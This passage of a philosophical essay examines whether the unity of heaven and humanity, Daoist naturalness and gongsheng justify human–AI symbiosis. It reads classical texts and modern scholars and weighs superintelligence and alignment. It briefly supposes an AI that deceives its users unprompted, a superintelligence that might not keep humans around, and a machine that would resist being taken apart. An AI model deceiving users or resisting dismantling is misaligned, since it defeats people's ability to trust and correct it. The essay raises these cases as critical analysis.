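# The unity of heaven and humanity and Daoist naturalness as grounds for human–AI symbiosis

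## What the terms mean and what is claimed for AI

The unity of heaven and humanity (*tian ren he yi*), one of the best-known ideas in Chinese philosophy, is the view that humans belong to heaven or should come into accord with it. Daoism, which draws on two ancient books, the *Laozi* and the *Zhuangzi*, adds the ideas of naturalness (*ziran*), which is what a thing is and does when nothing forces it, and non-coercive action (*wuwei*), which is acting without forcing things against their own course. Some Chinese scholars now cite these ideas as grounds for thinking that humans can live together with artificial intelligence, even AI far more capable than they are.

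In *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*, Bing Song, who directs the Berggruen Institute's China Center in Beijing, tries to explain to English readers why AI has caused less alarm in China than in the West. Song's answer is partly that Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism do not put humans at the top of the universe. On this view, people have always lived beside beings more capable than themselves in some ways. Daoist teaching includes many immortals, and an AI might be just another kind of super-being.

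This may well explain the mood. Whether the old ideas also justify it depends a good deal on what they mean.

### Heaven, Dao and the ten thousand things

English translators usually write "heaven" for *tian*, but the Chinese word has a broader meaning. In the introduction to Song and Zhan's *Gongsheng Across Contexts* (2024), a collection of essays by philosophers, biologists and social scientists, Song draws on the philosopher Zhang Dainian to distinguish three senses. *Tian* can mean the supreme ruler of the cosmos, the natural surroundings in which people flourish and die, or the ultimate order of the cosmos, that is, the laws that all things follow.

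"Unity with heaven" means something different in each case. If tian is a ruler, unity looks like obedience, and Song reports that many people in China still see natural disasters as punishment for human misdeeds. If tian is the natural world, unity is roughly what an environmentalist would recommend. The sense of tian as cosmic order is harder to pin down. Suppose the order consists of physical laws: then nobody can step outside it, a data centre obeys it as faithfully as a forest does, and unity asks nothing of anyone. To give guidance, the order has to include some account of how people ought to live. (Scholars also dispute how old the doctrine is and whether it is one doctrine at all.)

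In Daoism, *Dao* ranks above tian. The word first meant a road, and in the *Laozi* it is the Way, the source and course of all things. Tradition credits this book of some five thousand characters to an archivist called Laozi, the "Old Master", in the sixth century BCE. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laozi* instead describes several collections of sayings that merged over time and reached a fairly stable form by the middle of the third century BCE. In chapter 42, Dao gives birth to one, one to two, two to three, and three to "the ten thousand things" (*wanwu*), the classical expression for everything that exists.

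Commentators have never agreed on what sort of process this is. In the commentary attributed to Heshang Gong, Dao is the source of a primordial energy, *qi*, which separates into heaven and earth and then blends to form human beings. Wang Bi, writing in the third century CE, read the sequence as logical, since "two" presupposes "one" and whatever grounds all beings cannot itself be a being. Neither reading makes Dao a god who issues orders.

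The ten thousand things are a broad class. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the natural order of the *Laozi* includes gods and spirits, as well as the family and the king, so a thing can belong to it without being part of wild nature. But one of the book's recurring images is *pu*, a plain block of uncarved wood, in contrast to the crafted and decorated objects that the world treasures. An AI system is highly crafted, so it is more like those objects than like the uncarved block.

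Modern authors writing about AI often cite the end of chapter 25, which in rough translation says that humans model themselves on earth, earth on heaven, heaven on Dao, and Dao on naturalness. Humans come last in this chain, which fits Song's point that they have no supreme place. But just before this, the chapter lists the king among the four great things in the universe, with Dao, heaven and earth. The chapter therefore places humans below heaven, but does not obviously make them equal to everything else.

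### Naturalness and non-coercive action

*Ziran* literally means "so of itself". In *Toward Pluralizing Reflection in HCI through Daoism*, which brings Daoist ideas into research on how people use computers, Zhu, Mah and Cho (2026) point out that it differs greatly from the modern concept of nature. The two are easy to confuse because modern Chinese uses the same word for the natural world. A reader who takes the last step of chapter 25 as "Dao follows nature" will mistake it for environmental advice.

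It is less clear how Dao can model itself on naturalness if Dao is the greatest thing there is. *Ziran and Continuous Orderly Transformation* (2025), an article from Peking University's philosophy department, retells an argument over this from the Tang dynasty (618–907). A Buddhist monk put the problem to a Daoist, who answered that Dao and naturalness are the same. The monk asked whether, in that case, naturalness also models itself on Dao. The Daoist said no, and the monk concluded that the two could not be identical.

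The article addresses this difficulty by asking whose naturalness the line refers to. The word occurs in only five places in the *Laozi*. In chapter 17, when a good ruler's work is complete, the common people say that they are like this of themselves. In chapter 51, Dao gives things life but does not command them. In chapter 64, the sage assists the naturalness of the ten thousand things and does not dare to force them. On this reading, naturalness belongs to things and to ordinary people, and Dao and the ruler do not coerce them. Dao can therefore "follow" the naturalness of things without losing rank, because in chapter 34 its greatness lies in nourishing everything without acting as lord.

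Other scholars disagree. Some attribute naturalness to Dao and the sage, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes the word to describe how Dao itself works, since Dao has nothing beyond itself to copy. Song quotes a similar translation: "The law of the dao is its being what it is." Chapter 64 best supports the Peking article's reading, since there the naturalness plainly belongs to the ten thousand things. Chapter 23, where speaking rarely is *ziran*, is harder to reconcile with that reading, and the article has to interpret "speaking" as a ruler's commands.

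In Song's translation, the last line of chapter 25 describes the cosmos without prescribing conduct for anyone in particular. If the article is right, the line sets a pattern for the powerful: a ruler should leave things to go their own way, as the source of everything does. The article's reading is far more useful to anyone who wants an ethics for the strong and the weak living together.

Chapter 64 also shows that *wuwei* cannot mean doing nothing, because the sage *assists*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the term mainly by contrasting it with action driven by self-serving desire. The *Laozi* condemns aggressive war, cruel punishment and heavy taxation as products of a ruler's desire for wealth and power, though it does not rule out all fighting. It is just as critical of well-intentioned interference, including the Confucian programme of making people better by moral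 effort, on the ground that attempts to "improve" people cut them off from the goodness they already have.

The philosopher Lao Sze-kwang pointed out that anyone who praises the natural needs to say what counts as unnatural. Deceit, for instance, also grows out of natural abilities. Likewise, if an AI deceives its users when nobody has told it to, it is unclear whether this is the system's naturalness or a departure from it. *Ziran and Continuous Orderly Transformation* proposes that naturalness covers changes that are orderly and able to continue, and excludes excessive desire, which a ruler may curb. This standard would count against a machine whose pursuits wrecked everything around it. But it is a modern interpreter's reconstruction, since the *Laozi* never defines naturalness.

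The most quotable line about unity comes from the second chapter of the *Zhuangzi*, where a speaker says that heaven and earth were born together with him and that he and the ten thousand things are one. Song paraphrases this as Zhuangzi's teaching that the universe and man are one, but the line is less straightforward in context. It immediately follows claims that nothing in the world is bigger than the tip of an autumn hair and that nobody has lived longer than a dead child. The speaker then asks how, if everything is already one, there can be any words left to say so, and observes that calling it one has already added a second thing, the word.

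In *Zhuangzi*, a translation with commentary, Eno (2010) reads the book as presenting the cosmos as an undivided whole that language cuts up into separate items, though he advises readers not to assume that Zhuangzi believes whatever he states as fact. In the unity Eno describes, people who see themselves as part of Dao have no reason to prefer taking part in it as a living person to taking part as a corpse that fertilises the fields. This idea may console people about their own deaths, but it gives no assurance that humanity will last.

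### Symbiosis and *gongsheng*

Writers on AI often call a shared future with machines "symbiosis", usually meaning a lasting and mutually beneficial life together. Biologists use the word in a weaker sense, which does not require mutual benefit. The botanist Anton de Bary brought it into biology in a lecture to German naturalists and physicians in 1878. *English translation of Heinrich Anton de Bary's 1878 speech* (Oulhen, Schulz and Carrier, 2016) gives his definition as "the living together of differently named organisms", meaning different species. His first example, which he called the best known, was parasitism, and the lecture mentions tapeworms and the organism that causes potato blight.

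De Bary was cautious about claiming benefits, even where the partners seemed to live together well. He described a small water fern, *Azolla*, whose leaves all have a cavity with a blue-green alga living inside. He had no evidence that either helped the other, and could say only that they did no serious harm, or the association would not exist. He also discussed lichens, in which a fungus and an alga live as one body. The fungus makes up most of the lichen and encloses the alga, but it dies without the alga's products, while the alga can usually live alone. The enclosed alga does well, and its cells grow larger and greener than they do outside. De Bary proposed to distinguish antagonistic from mutualistic symbiosis, and added that no exact boundary separates them.

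Later biologists sorted these relationships by their effect on each partner's fitness, meaning roughly its success in surviving and reproducing. *A new lexicon in the age of microbiome research* sets out the usual scheme:

| Type | One partner | The other partner |
|---|---|---|
| Mutualism | benefits | benefits |
| Commensalism | benefits | is unaffected |
| Parasitism | benefits | suffers harm |

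A relationship can also move from one row to another. *A realism-based approach to an ontological representation of symbiotic interactions* gives the example of *Staphylococcus aureus*, a bacterium that can live harmlessly on a person and later cause an infection. For more than a century, some biologists wanted to use "symbiosis" only for mutualism. Martin and Schwab, in *Symbiosis*, found that general textbooks were gradually returning to de Bary's broad definition, and according to *Structural plasticity in root-fungal symbioses*, the narrow definition has essentially disappeared.

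The Chinese word for symbiosis is *gongsheng*, from characters for togetherness and for living or growing. Its early uses were not always positive. One that Song mentions describes two kinds of tree growing into each other at a royal court, which in the historian Sima Qian's telling was an omen that frightened the king. A Daoist scripture of the Han dynasty, the *Taiping jing*, uses the term more than fifty times, including for people and other creatures growing and prospering together. The term's modern popularity came by way of Japan, where the same two characters (read *kyōsei*) became a popular social ideal from the 1980s. Chinese writers took it up in the mid-1990s and have since applied it to everything from medicine to international relations.

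The word now carries approval. Song calls it a "highly desired" framework of thinking in both countries and says that biological symbiosis expresses no such preference. The contributors to Song and Zhan therefore agreed not to equate the two, and the editors chose "co-becoming" as a rough English version, a term now associated with a whole philosophy. The Berggruen Institute's *A Future of Symbiosis and Coexistence* does not keep the words apart. Its subtitle, "What Is Symbiosis, and Why Should We Want It?", implies that symbiosis is desirable, although the biological term can also cover harmful relationships such as potato blight.

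So an author who shows that humans and AI will live in close and lasting association has established, at most, something like de Bary's symbiosis. The claim that both will benefit needs separate support. In a lichen, the larger partner depends on the smaller one, and it is far from obvious that a very capable AI would depend on people in the same way.

### Superintelligence, alignment and three questions

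Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all cognitive abilities. Alignment means making an AI system's goals and conduct fit human intentions and values. As of December 2026, the leading models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI has also solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. These results do not yet amount to superintelligence, but some AI already outperforms people in particular fields, and the methods for aligning and monitoring it are still imperfect.

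Proposals for human–AI symbiosis use the unity of heaven and humanity and Daoist naturalness in quite different ways. Three questions make the proposals easier to compare. These questions are this report's own and should not be attributed to the authors it discusses.

AI could fit into the old scheme in three ways. It could be heaven-like, a power or order to which humans should conform. It could be one of the ten thousand things, with a naturalness of its own that a sage would assist and not force, which would make the heavy training that alignment involves look suspect. Or it could be human artifice, closer to the carved block than to the plain one, and respect for naturalness would then be a reason to hold it back. Song's essay contains more than one of these answers. Song writes that AI is "not a 'natural' development" and sometimes needs suppressing, but a few lines later that it may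 be one more super-being among the immortals.

It also matters whether the idea is meant to instruct humans or the AI. The *Laozi* often addresses rulers, and chapter 64 advises restraint for the sage, who is in a position to coerce. While people build and train the models, that advice applies to people. With a superintelligence the positions would be reversed, and the machine would most need the advice against coercion. A proposal that then teaches only humans to be calm and yielding leaves out the stronger party, but one that includes the machine has to explain why it would follow the advice.

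The last question is whether the conclusion depends on the tradition. One way to find out is to remove the quotations and see whether the remaining reasons still support it. Sometimes the tradition supplies a premise that is hard to get elsewhere, and sometimes it only adds quotations to advice that an engineer might give anyway. Song, for example, gives as one reason for the calm that many Chinese philosophers are not convinced that machine intelligence will exceed human intelligence. That is a forecast about technology that doesn't draw on Laozi or Zhuangzi, and it has become much harder to believe.

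## Whether the unity of heaven and humanity is one ancient doctrine

The four-character phrase *tian ren he yi* does not occur in any text from the classical age of Chinese philosophy, which ended in 221 BCE. Fan He (2022) points out in *How heaven and humanity are united as one* that it does not occur in Han dynasty texts (202 BCE–220 CE) either. The philosopher Zhang Zai (1020–1077) introduced it about 1,500 years after Confucius.

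Fan He accepts that an idea can be older than its name. Ren (2026), in *From Religious Unity of Heaven and Humanity to Philosophical Unity of Heaven and Humanity*, also credits Zhang Zai with the phrase but traces the idea back to stories about legendary kings. But the older texts unite different things in different ways, and some seem to be about keeping heaven and humans apart.

### The severing of heaven and earth

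Lu Guolong, a scholar of Daoism, treats unity with heaven as the shared ideal of Chinese thought. Lu says Confucians start from human relationships and moral education and work up towards heaven, while Daoists start from the Way of heaven and reach unity by living human life in accordance with naturalness. Lu also thinks the ideal could heal a Western split between technological science and the humanistic spirit. Some writers now hope it can do something similar for AI.

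Huang and Zhao (2026) object in *Daoist Unique Pursuit of Tianren Heyi* (*Religions*) that Lu takes unity for granted as a permanent feature of Chinese culture. Their oldest evidence comes from the inscriptions on Shang dynasty oracle bones, the earliest Chinese writing available to them. In these inscriptions, the high god Di governed human fortunes, but people could not sacrifice to Di directly. They made offerings to their own ancestors, who might visit Di as guests and plead for the living. Most of the inscriptions are questions to an oracle, such as which day would be good for starting a war or a journey, and record no offering.

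Huang and Zhao then cite two classical books. In the *Guoyu* (*Discourses of the States*), a minister explains that people and spirits originally did not mix, and that specialists handled all dealings between them. When this order later broke down, every household did its own shamanic work, the people ran out of things to sacrifice, and heaven's blessings stopped. The legendary ruler Zhuanxu then put one official in charge of heaven and another in charge of earth, which cut communication between the two. In the shorter version in the *Shangshu* (*Book of Documents*), the severing follows cruel punishments among the Miao people. Huang and Zhao, largely following the historian Michael Puett, conclude that the early ideal was separation, and that these texts treat mixing as a disaster.

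Ren reads the same passages in the opposite way, as describing a unity that the ruling class monopolised, because the severing shut out ordinary people while rulers and their shamans kept their access to heaven. Confucians and Daoists later broke the monopoly by teaching that any individual could reach heaven or Dao through self-cultivation. This is a plausible account of who held power, but if "unity" can describe an arrangement that forbade nearly everyone to approach heaven, it is unclear what arrangement would not count as unity.

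Yu Zhejuan's *A Triple-narrative of "Dividing Heaven and Earth"* (2024) notes that the two accounts differ considerably and that interpreters have never agreed on how to read them. Both are also later stories about a legendary age. The oracle bones are better evidence, since they come from the period they describe, and at least for the Shang they support Huang and Zhao.

The rest of their history is shakier. They describe four "transgressions" in which people crossed the old boundary:

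- late Shang kings gave the name Di to dead royal ancestors;
- under the Zhou dynasty, heaven "gave birth" to humanity, which made the two the same kind of being;
- kings claimed heaven's mandate for themselves alone;
- the First Emperor, in the third century BCE, took a divine title while still alive.

Huang and Zhao also give the fourth place on this list to religious Daoism, and they date the phrase itself to the later Han, disagreeing with both Fan He and Ren. "Transgression" is a judgment based partly on Martin Luther's theology, which they use to criticize both Confucians and Daoists for trying to reach heaven by human effort. A reader can reject that judgment and still accept their main conclusion, that the doctrine is a product of history and differs from school to school.

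### Dong Zhongshu, the Daoists and Zhang Zai

The closest wording before Zhang Zai is in the *Luxuriant Dew of the Spring and Autumn Annals*, traditionally credited to the Han Confucian Dong Zhongshu (179–104 BCE). One passage calls heaven and humans one because heaven, too, has joy and anger, sorrow and pleasure. Another calls them one with respect to names, because names agree with both things and heaven. The book also matches the human body to the cosmos, pairing the four limbs with the four seasons.

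For Dong, this likeness meant that heaven responds to people's conduct, especially that of rulers. Good government brings favourable signs, and disasters warn a bad ruler, which gives the powerful a reason to behave. But this only works if heaven notices and cares, so an author who no longer believes in such a heaven cannot rely on its rewards and punishments to restrain the powerful.

The early Daoists held a different version, which Ren describes as a unity *under* Dao because the *Laozi* ranks heaven below Dao. In chapter 39, heaven is clear only because it has obtained "the One", which Ren takes to be Dao, and without it heaven might split apart. Humans and heaven both depend on Dao, and people recover the unity by returning to the plain state that Dao gave them.

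The *Zhuangzi* complicates the idea of one ancient doctrine, because it often sets heaven and humans against each other. It says that the four feet of oxen and horses are heaven, while the halter on the horse and the ring through the ox's nose are human, and that the human should not destroy the heavenly. "Heaven" here means what is so without interference, and "human" means artifice. People can still become one with heaven, because their original nature comes from Dao, but they do it by forgetting their bodies and their cleverness. By this definition an AI system is artifice, like the halter, and unity with heaven would presumably mean relying on it less.

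Religious Daoism later gave unity a bodily meaning, which Huang and Zhao regard as the distinctively Daoist one. Practitioners of "external alchemy" refined elixirs. Those of "internal alchemy" meditated and circulated *qi* through a body they thought worked the same way as the cosmos. Both groups aimed to live for ever, a goal that had little to do with other species.

The phrase "unity of heaven and humanity" first appears in a sentence about Confucian learning by Zhang Zai, himself a Confucian. He writes that Confucians reach sincerity through understanding and understanding through sincerity, and that heaven and humanity are therefore one. Tang Daixing (2017), in *Clarifying the Starting Point of the "Unity of Heaven and Humanity"*, argues that "humanity" here means sages, that "heaven" means heavenly virtue, and that reading the phrase as harmony between humans and nature departs from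 its meaning.

This seems right about the sentence. But Zhang Zai also wrote the *Western Inscription*, in which heaven and earth are everyone's parents, all people are siblings and all things are companions, because the same *qi* makes up their bodies. *Analysis of the relationship between heaven and man in Neo-Confucianism* (Tang and Li, 2024) draws an ethic of love for nature from the *Inscription*. So the ecological reading has a basis in Zhang Zai, though not in the famous phrase.

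Another Song philosopher, Cheng Hao, disliked the wording because uniting heaven and humanity implies that they were once separate. The philosopher Roger Ames takes a similar view in an entry that Wen and Lu (2024) reprint in *Keywords of Roger Ames's Comparative Confucian Philosophy*, where he says that the phrase names a continuity rather than the joining of two separate things. Zhang Dainian defended the word "unity" in a 1985 article, which Tang and Li quote. He took it to mean that two opposing sides are closely connected and inseparable, though still distinct.

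Cheng Hao's version is hard to apply to AI, since humans existed for a very long time without it. Zhang Dainian's is easier to apply, because two distinct parties can become inseparable. But inseparability doesn't show that both parties benefit, since the parasites de Bary described were often inseparable from their hosts too.

### Xunzi's division of labour

Xunzi, a Confucian of the third century BCE, thought it most important to know where heaven's work ends and human work begins. In his view, heaven follows the same patterns whoever is on the throne. He thought nobody should fear eclipses and unseasonable storms, which are rare but carry no message. Heaven has its seasons, earth has its resources, and humans have government. According to Yang (2025), in *Pre-Qin Confucian Views of Heaven Should Not Be Read Religiously*, this division and Xunzi's claim that the sage does not seek to know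 heaven opened an important line in later Confucian thought.

Xunzi complained that Zhuangzi focused so exclusively on heaven that he overlooked the human. His complaint is partly practical, since people who wait on the cosmic order may neglect work that only people can do. The same objection applies to anyone who expects relations with AI to turn out well once humans follow the natural course of things. Xunzi would presumably have considered controlling dangerous machines a job for government.

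Xunzi was not alone in separating heaven from humans. *Qiongda yi shi*, a bamboo manuscript from Guodian, also gives them separate parts. In it, "heaven" means something like luck, the times and encounters that nobody controls. Ren nevertheless counts Xunzi as ultimately a believer in unity, because Xunzi thought that a calm and concentrated mind could comprehend the whole world and that a sincere one could transform things. Ren may be right about Xunzi's ideal person, but if the best-known argument for dividing heaven from humans also counts as an example of their unity, it is hard to think of a Chinese text that would not.

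### A modern slogan and a proposed replacement

The same worry arises in the debate over Yu Ying-shih, a historian who defended the importance of the doctrine. In the preface to *The Axial Breakthrough and the Ritual and Music Tradition*, a chapter of a longer study, Yu explains that "heaven" broadly stands for a transcendent world and "humanity" for the actual one. Both existed before the "Axial breakthrough", which changed how they were related. The philosopher Karl Jaspers gave this name to an intellectual awakening in several civilisations during the first millennium BCE.

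Yu held that the unity of heaven and humanity is a way of thinking, not a theory with a fixed meaning, so a text can express it without using the phrase. According to Fan He, the scholar Liu Xiaogan replied that every ancient Chinese thinker discussed heaven or the cosmos, so with enough analysis almost any thought can count as an example of it.

Cao (2019), in *The Two Basic Clues for "The Mutual Compliance between Nature and Human"*, accuses Yu of reducing a complicated history to a single development, from an "old" unity to a "new" one, to suit Jaspers's theory. Cao distinguishes the view that humans comply with heaven, which was mainstream before 221 BCE, from the view that heaven complies with humans. This distinction is useful for AI because an author who applies it has to say who must adapt to whom.

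The phrase became famous in the twentieth century. Fan He reports at least 330 uses in texts of the Yuan, Ming and Qing dynasties (1271–1912), with no agreed meaning, and Liu found no philosopher of those centuries who built a system on it. After the May Fourth Movement of 1919, many intellectuals blamed tradition for holding China back, and tradition's defenders looked for something it could offer the world. They chose the unity of heaven and humanity but disagreed about what it meant. Jin Yuelin took it as the merging of subject and object, Qian Mu as harmony between human life and heaven's mandate, and Ji Xianlin as harmony with nature, which he thought could help repair the environment.

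Fan He is sceptical about the last of these, because the ecology of northern China had deteriorated badly long before industry arrived. An ideal of harmony did not by itself stop people from cutting down trees when they had good reasons to. The deterioration is less surprising if Tang Daixing is right that the phrase was never about nature.

Fan He proposes to replace the phrase with *tong*, a word that the classical schools did use. Different things are *tong* when they share something and are one *with respect to it*. The schools developed the idea in different ways:

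| Term | School | How heaven and humans become one |
|---|---|---|
| *shangtong* | Mohist | Everyone conforms to their superiors, up to the ruler and finally to heaven, which wants people to care for one another |
| *datong* | Confucian | People follow ritual spontaneously and look after others' parents and children as well as their own |
| *xuantong* | Daoist | A person gives up joy, anger and judgements of right and wrong, controls the breath, and treats all things without distinction |

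I don't think this rescues a single doctrine.

The three ideals, obedience, public spirit and detachment, have little in common. The *datong* passage that Fan He quotes also mentions the great Way, not heaven, so connecting it to heaven requires a further argument through ritual. But *tong* makes the differences hard to miss. Anyone citing the Mohist version in favour of life with superintelligence would notice that it requires the lower ranks to accept whatever their superiors judge to be right.

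### Why naturalness is not nature

The translation of *ziran* causes a similar confusion. O'Neill (2026), in *Natural but not ziran*, notes that the term has been equated with "nature" only since around the end of the nineteenth century. "Natural" can mean what happens when nothing gets in the way, an original primitive state, or the most general patterns of the world. In the *Laozi*, *ziran* mainly has the first meaning.

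The *Laozi* also praises restraint, such as knowing what is enough and when to stop. If *ziran* is simply nature, then restraint looks unnatural and the book seems to contradict itself. O'Neill answers that restraint belongs to a different pattern, reversal, which chapter 40 calls the movement of Dao. Things unfold outwards and also return. Both movements are natural in the third sense, but only the unfolding is *ziran*.

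O'Neill draws on semiotics, the study of signs, to argue that a translator has to map the relations among a whole set of terms and cannot just swap one word for another. A reader who looks only at *ziran* will miss the terms that balance it. Some writers on economics have made this mistake when using the *Laozi* to support free markets. The parallel argument about AI would be that the technology is developing of itself, that Daoism teaches people to follow nature, and that nobody should therefore hold AI back. This argument treats "unimpeded" as if it meant "how the world works", and it leaves out the book's teaching about stopping.

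O'Neill leans towards the disputed view that *ziran* belongs to things and people rather than to Dao. The point about restraint does not depend on this, because chapter 44 plainly states that knowing when to stop keeps a person out of danger.

### What a modern author has to specify

An author who bases a conclusion about AI on the unity of heaven and humanity has to say what "heaven" means, in what respect humans are one with it, and who must change to bring the unity about. The author also has to say whether the unity already exists, in which case no one has to do anything, or still has to be achieved. If it takes moral effort, as it does for Zhang Zai, it can guide conduct, but the author needs some reason to expect that effort from a machine.

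*The Basic Problem of the Thesis of the Unity of Heaven and Man* critiques the doctrine from the standpoint of analytic philosophy, using Laozi and Zhang Zai as its cases. It makes the harsher claim that the tradition confuses cosmic order with moral order and that no version of the doctrine is coherent. The claim is sweeping, and Zhang Zai's defenders would answer that his heaven was moral from the start. But anyone who argues from "everything belongs to one order" to "humans and AI should live well together" must supply a moral premise.

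Defenders can reply that a living tradition may be reinterpreted, as this one has been. The mandate had mainly concerned kings until Confucius, on Ren's account, extended it to everyone. Cheng Hao revised Zhang Zai. Zhang Dainian argued that affirming unity after learning to distinguish oneself from nature is a higher stage of understanding than never having made the distinction. Song and Zhan include a chapter called "The Re-engineering of *Gongsheng*".

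There is nothing wrong with making a new version of the unity of heaven and humanity for an age of AI. But anyone who does so cannot also claim that Chinese civilisation has always believed it, and has to explain why anyone should prefer it to Xunzi's division of labour between the two, which is just as traditional and considerably older than the phrase "unity of heaven and humanity".

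## Classical Daoist stories about machines, training and beings above humans

The classical Daoist books contain stories about machines, about creatures that people try to improve, and about beings who have outgrown ordinary human life, but no theory of technology. These stories bear on AI more directly than general statements about heaven do. They sometimes conflict, partly because different people wrote them over several centuries.

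### The gardener and the machine heart

In chapter 12 of the *Zhuangzi*, Zigong, a disciple of Confucius, meets an old man watering a vegetable garden. The man carries water from a well in a jar and gets very little done. Zigong recommends a well-sweep, a wooden lever with a heavy back end, which can water a hundred plots in a day. The gardener replies that his teacher warned him that machines lead to machine affairs, and machine affairs lead to machine hearts (*jixin*), meaning scheming minds. He says that a scheming mind loses its simplicity, the spirit becomes restless, and Dao will not stay there. He knows about the well-sweep but would be ashamed to use it.

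The gardener cares about what people become by using the machine, not whether it works or might hurt someone. By his argument, a perfectly obedient AI would be as objectionable as a dangerous one, and perhaps more so, since people would use it more.

The story continues after his speech, however. In James Legge's Victorian translation, on the Chinese Text Project's *Heaven and Earth* page, Zigong goes home deeply impressed and tells Confucius, who is less so. Confucius answers that the man only pretends to practise the arts of the earliest age. He knows the first thing but not what follows from it, and he manages what is inside himself but not what is outside. Someone who had really recovered simplicity could enjoy himself among ordinary people and their ways. (The verb that Legge translates as pretence can also mean "borrow", so the judgement may be milder than it looks.)

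The philosopher Capra (2026), in *Daoism, Heidegger, and AI*, reads the story as a warning about one way of using machines. The *ji* in "machine heart" originally meant the trigger of a crossbow or a weaving machine, and its compounds suggest a process that keeps going by itself once it is set off. The danger is that people start to work like this too. Capra compares the story with chapter 80 of the *Laozi*, where the inhabitants of a small state have boats, carriages and weapons that they could use if they had to, but leave them unused.

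That is a stricter standard than using AI responsibly. The inhabitants can leave the boats unused because their lives don't depend on them. An economy that ran on AI might lose the freedom to stop using it long before anyone tried to.

### The automaton at King Mu's court

Chapter 5 of the *Liezi*, a later Daoist book, describes a machine that is much more like AI. King Mu of Zhou is travelling home from the west when a craftsman called Yan Shi presents a performer he has made. It sings in tune when Yan Shi pushes its cheek and dances in time when he takes its hand. The king believes it is a man, so when it winks at his concubines he is furious and wants to execute Yan Shi immediately. Yan Shi cuts the figure open to show that it is only leather, wood, glue and lacquer.

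The king then experiments on it. Without its heart the figure cannot speak, without its liver it cannot see, and without its kidneys it cannot walk. (AI researchers do something similar when they disable part of a neural network to find out what that part does.) Finally satisfied, the king asks whether human skill can equal the Creator's, and takes the machine home.

This story is probably some seven centuries younger than Capra suggests. Capra dates the *Liezi* to the fourth century BCE and calls the story apparently the first reflection on AI in literature. Milburn (2025), in *Tang Dynasty Rhapsodies on Puppetry*, points out that it closely resembles Indian tales in Buddhist scriptures, and that the consort who watches the show with the king became known only after a tomb text was discovered in the third century CE. The classical Daoist story that sounds most like modern AI therefore probably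 has a Buddhist plot.

Capra argues that the automaton story undermines the opposition between human artifice and nature. In his view, both the automaton and a computer are made of natural materials, and a computer's silicon and electricity are as natural as the impulses in a brain. But the distinction matters to the king, who calms down because the man who winked at his women turns out to be an artefact. Zhang Zhan, who wrote a commentary on the *Liezi* in the fourth century CE, also resisted this kind of conclusion. He considered people who thought that a mechanism produces human intelligence badly mistaken, because he believed that a thing must have a spirit controlling it.

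Milburn notes that the figure seems to wink of its own accord, and the king and the craftsman both move quickly to regain authority over it. The Tang dynasty poet Lin Zi later made the figure harmless again by retelling the story with a puppet on strings. The king accepts the machine with delight only after he has watched its maker take it apart, so the story offers no help with a machine that would resist being taken apart.

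### Cook Ding's knife

The *Zhuangzi* portrays tools more favorably when they are in skilled hands. In chapter 3, Cook Ding cuts up an ox for Lord Wenhui so smoothly that he seems to be dancing. An ordinary cook needs a new knife every month because he hacks, and a good cook needs one every year. Ding's knife has lasted nineteen years and thousands of oxen because he guides the blade through the gaps between the joints. When he reaches a difficult knot, he slows down and barely moves the knife. Lord Wenhui says he has learned from this how to nurture life.

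Readers commonly take Ding as the model of *wuwei* because he never has to force the blade. An excerpt from the book *Machine Decision Is Not Final*, published in Big Think (2025), compares this effortlessness to machine learning, where abilities develop from the bottom up. In that comparison, the AI is the cook, not the knife. This is less comforting than it sounds, because Ding's close attention to the ox's natural lines allows him to take it apart and does the ox no good.

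In *Dominating Things Without Being Dominated by Objects*, Lu Jun (2025), a doctoral student of Daoism at Sichuan University, describes an ideal of human–machine symbiosis in which human dignity is central and technology assists people as the knife assists Cook Ding. The title comes from chapter 20 of the *Zhuangzi* and means using things without being used by them.

Lu Jun thinks people are already failing at this. Recommendation algorithms and credit scores increasingly determine what counts as important, and wearable sensors turn bodily experience into data. People who hand their decisions to a system also get less practice at judging, and it becomes unclear who is responsible when the system gets something wrong.

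The remedy consists of four principles, each of which takes a Daoist phrase and attaches it to current practice:

| Daoist phrase | What Lu Jun asks for |
|---|---|
| Dao follows naturalness | Energy-saving algorithms and respect for ecosystems |
| Governing by non-coercive action | Systems that monitor and correct themselves within ethical limits |
| The equality of things | Audits for bias, and benefits for all groups of users |
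| The usefulness of the useless | AI for art, education and mental health, beyond mere efficiency |

Most of this does not depend on Zhuangzi. An engineer can audit an algorithm for bias without believing that all things are equal in Dao. The warning about dependence draws more on the tradition, since it comes from the gardener's speech. Lu Jun also claims that AI is incapable of abstract conceptual reasoning, which is hard to maintain after its recent results in mathematics.

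The phrase about using things without being used by them comes from a story that matters more for superintelligence than any of the four principles. Zhuangzi sees a great tree that woodcutters leave standing because its timber is useless. He then stays with a friend, who kills a goose for dinner and chooses the one that cannot cackle, because it is useless. When his disciples ask which example to follow, Zhuangzi says he would take a position between usefulness and uselessness, but admits that even this would not keep him out of trouble. He says only someone who drifts along with Dao, using things without being used by them, escapes it. People who wonder whether a superintelligence would keep them around are in much the same position as the tree and the goose. Being useless to it might or might not save them, and the inner freedom Zhuangzi describes would not have kept the goose from being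 killed.

Capra uses the ideas of the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who drew on the Daoist classics, to discuss dependence. Heidegger thought that modern technology makes everything, including people, look like stock waiting for use. Capra calls the result alienation and distinguishes it from coercion, which is obvious and comes from outside. Alienation grows out of people's own choices and habits until they forget that they had alternatives, as might happen if translation software became so good that nobody bothered to learn languages. In another story from chapter 20, Zhuangzi aims a crossbow at a magpie, which is after a mantis, which is after a cicada. Each hunter is too absorbed to notice the danger behind it, and a park keeper catches Zhuangzi.

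Capra's remedy, taken from Heidegger, is "releasement", a way of living with technology without treating everything as a means to an end. Capra's example is *Hypnocracy*, a book about the manipulation of reality that an Italian publisher released in 2025 as the work of a Chinese philosopher, Jianwei Xun. Xun did not exist; the publisher's head and a group of collaborators had produced the book with AI. Capra thinks the scandal taught readers to be more critical. Perhaps it did, but people can practice releasement only if they are able to step back from their machines.

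### Hundun, Bo Le and the trouble with improvement

In the story that ends chapter 7 of the *Zhuangzi* (*The Normal Course for Rulers and Kings* on the Chinese Text Project), Hundun, or Chaos, rules the centre of the world and generously hosts Shu and Hu, the rulers of the southern and northern oceans. They want to repay him. Because everyone else has seven openings for seeing, hearing, eating and breathing and Hundun has none, they drill one for him each day. On the seventh day he dies.

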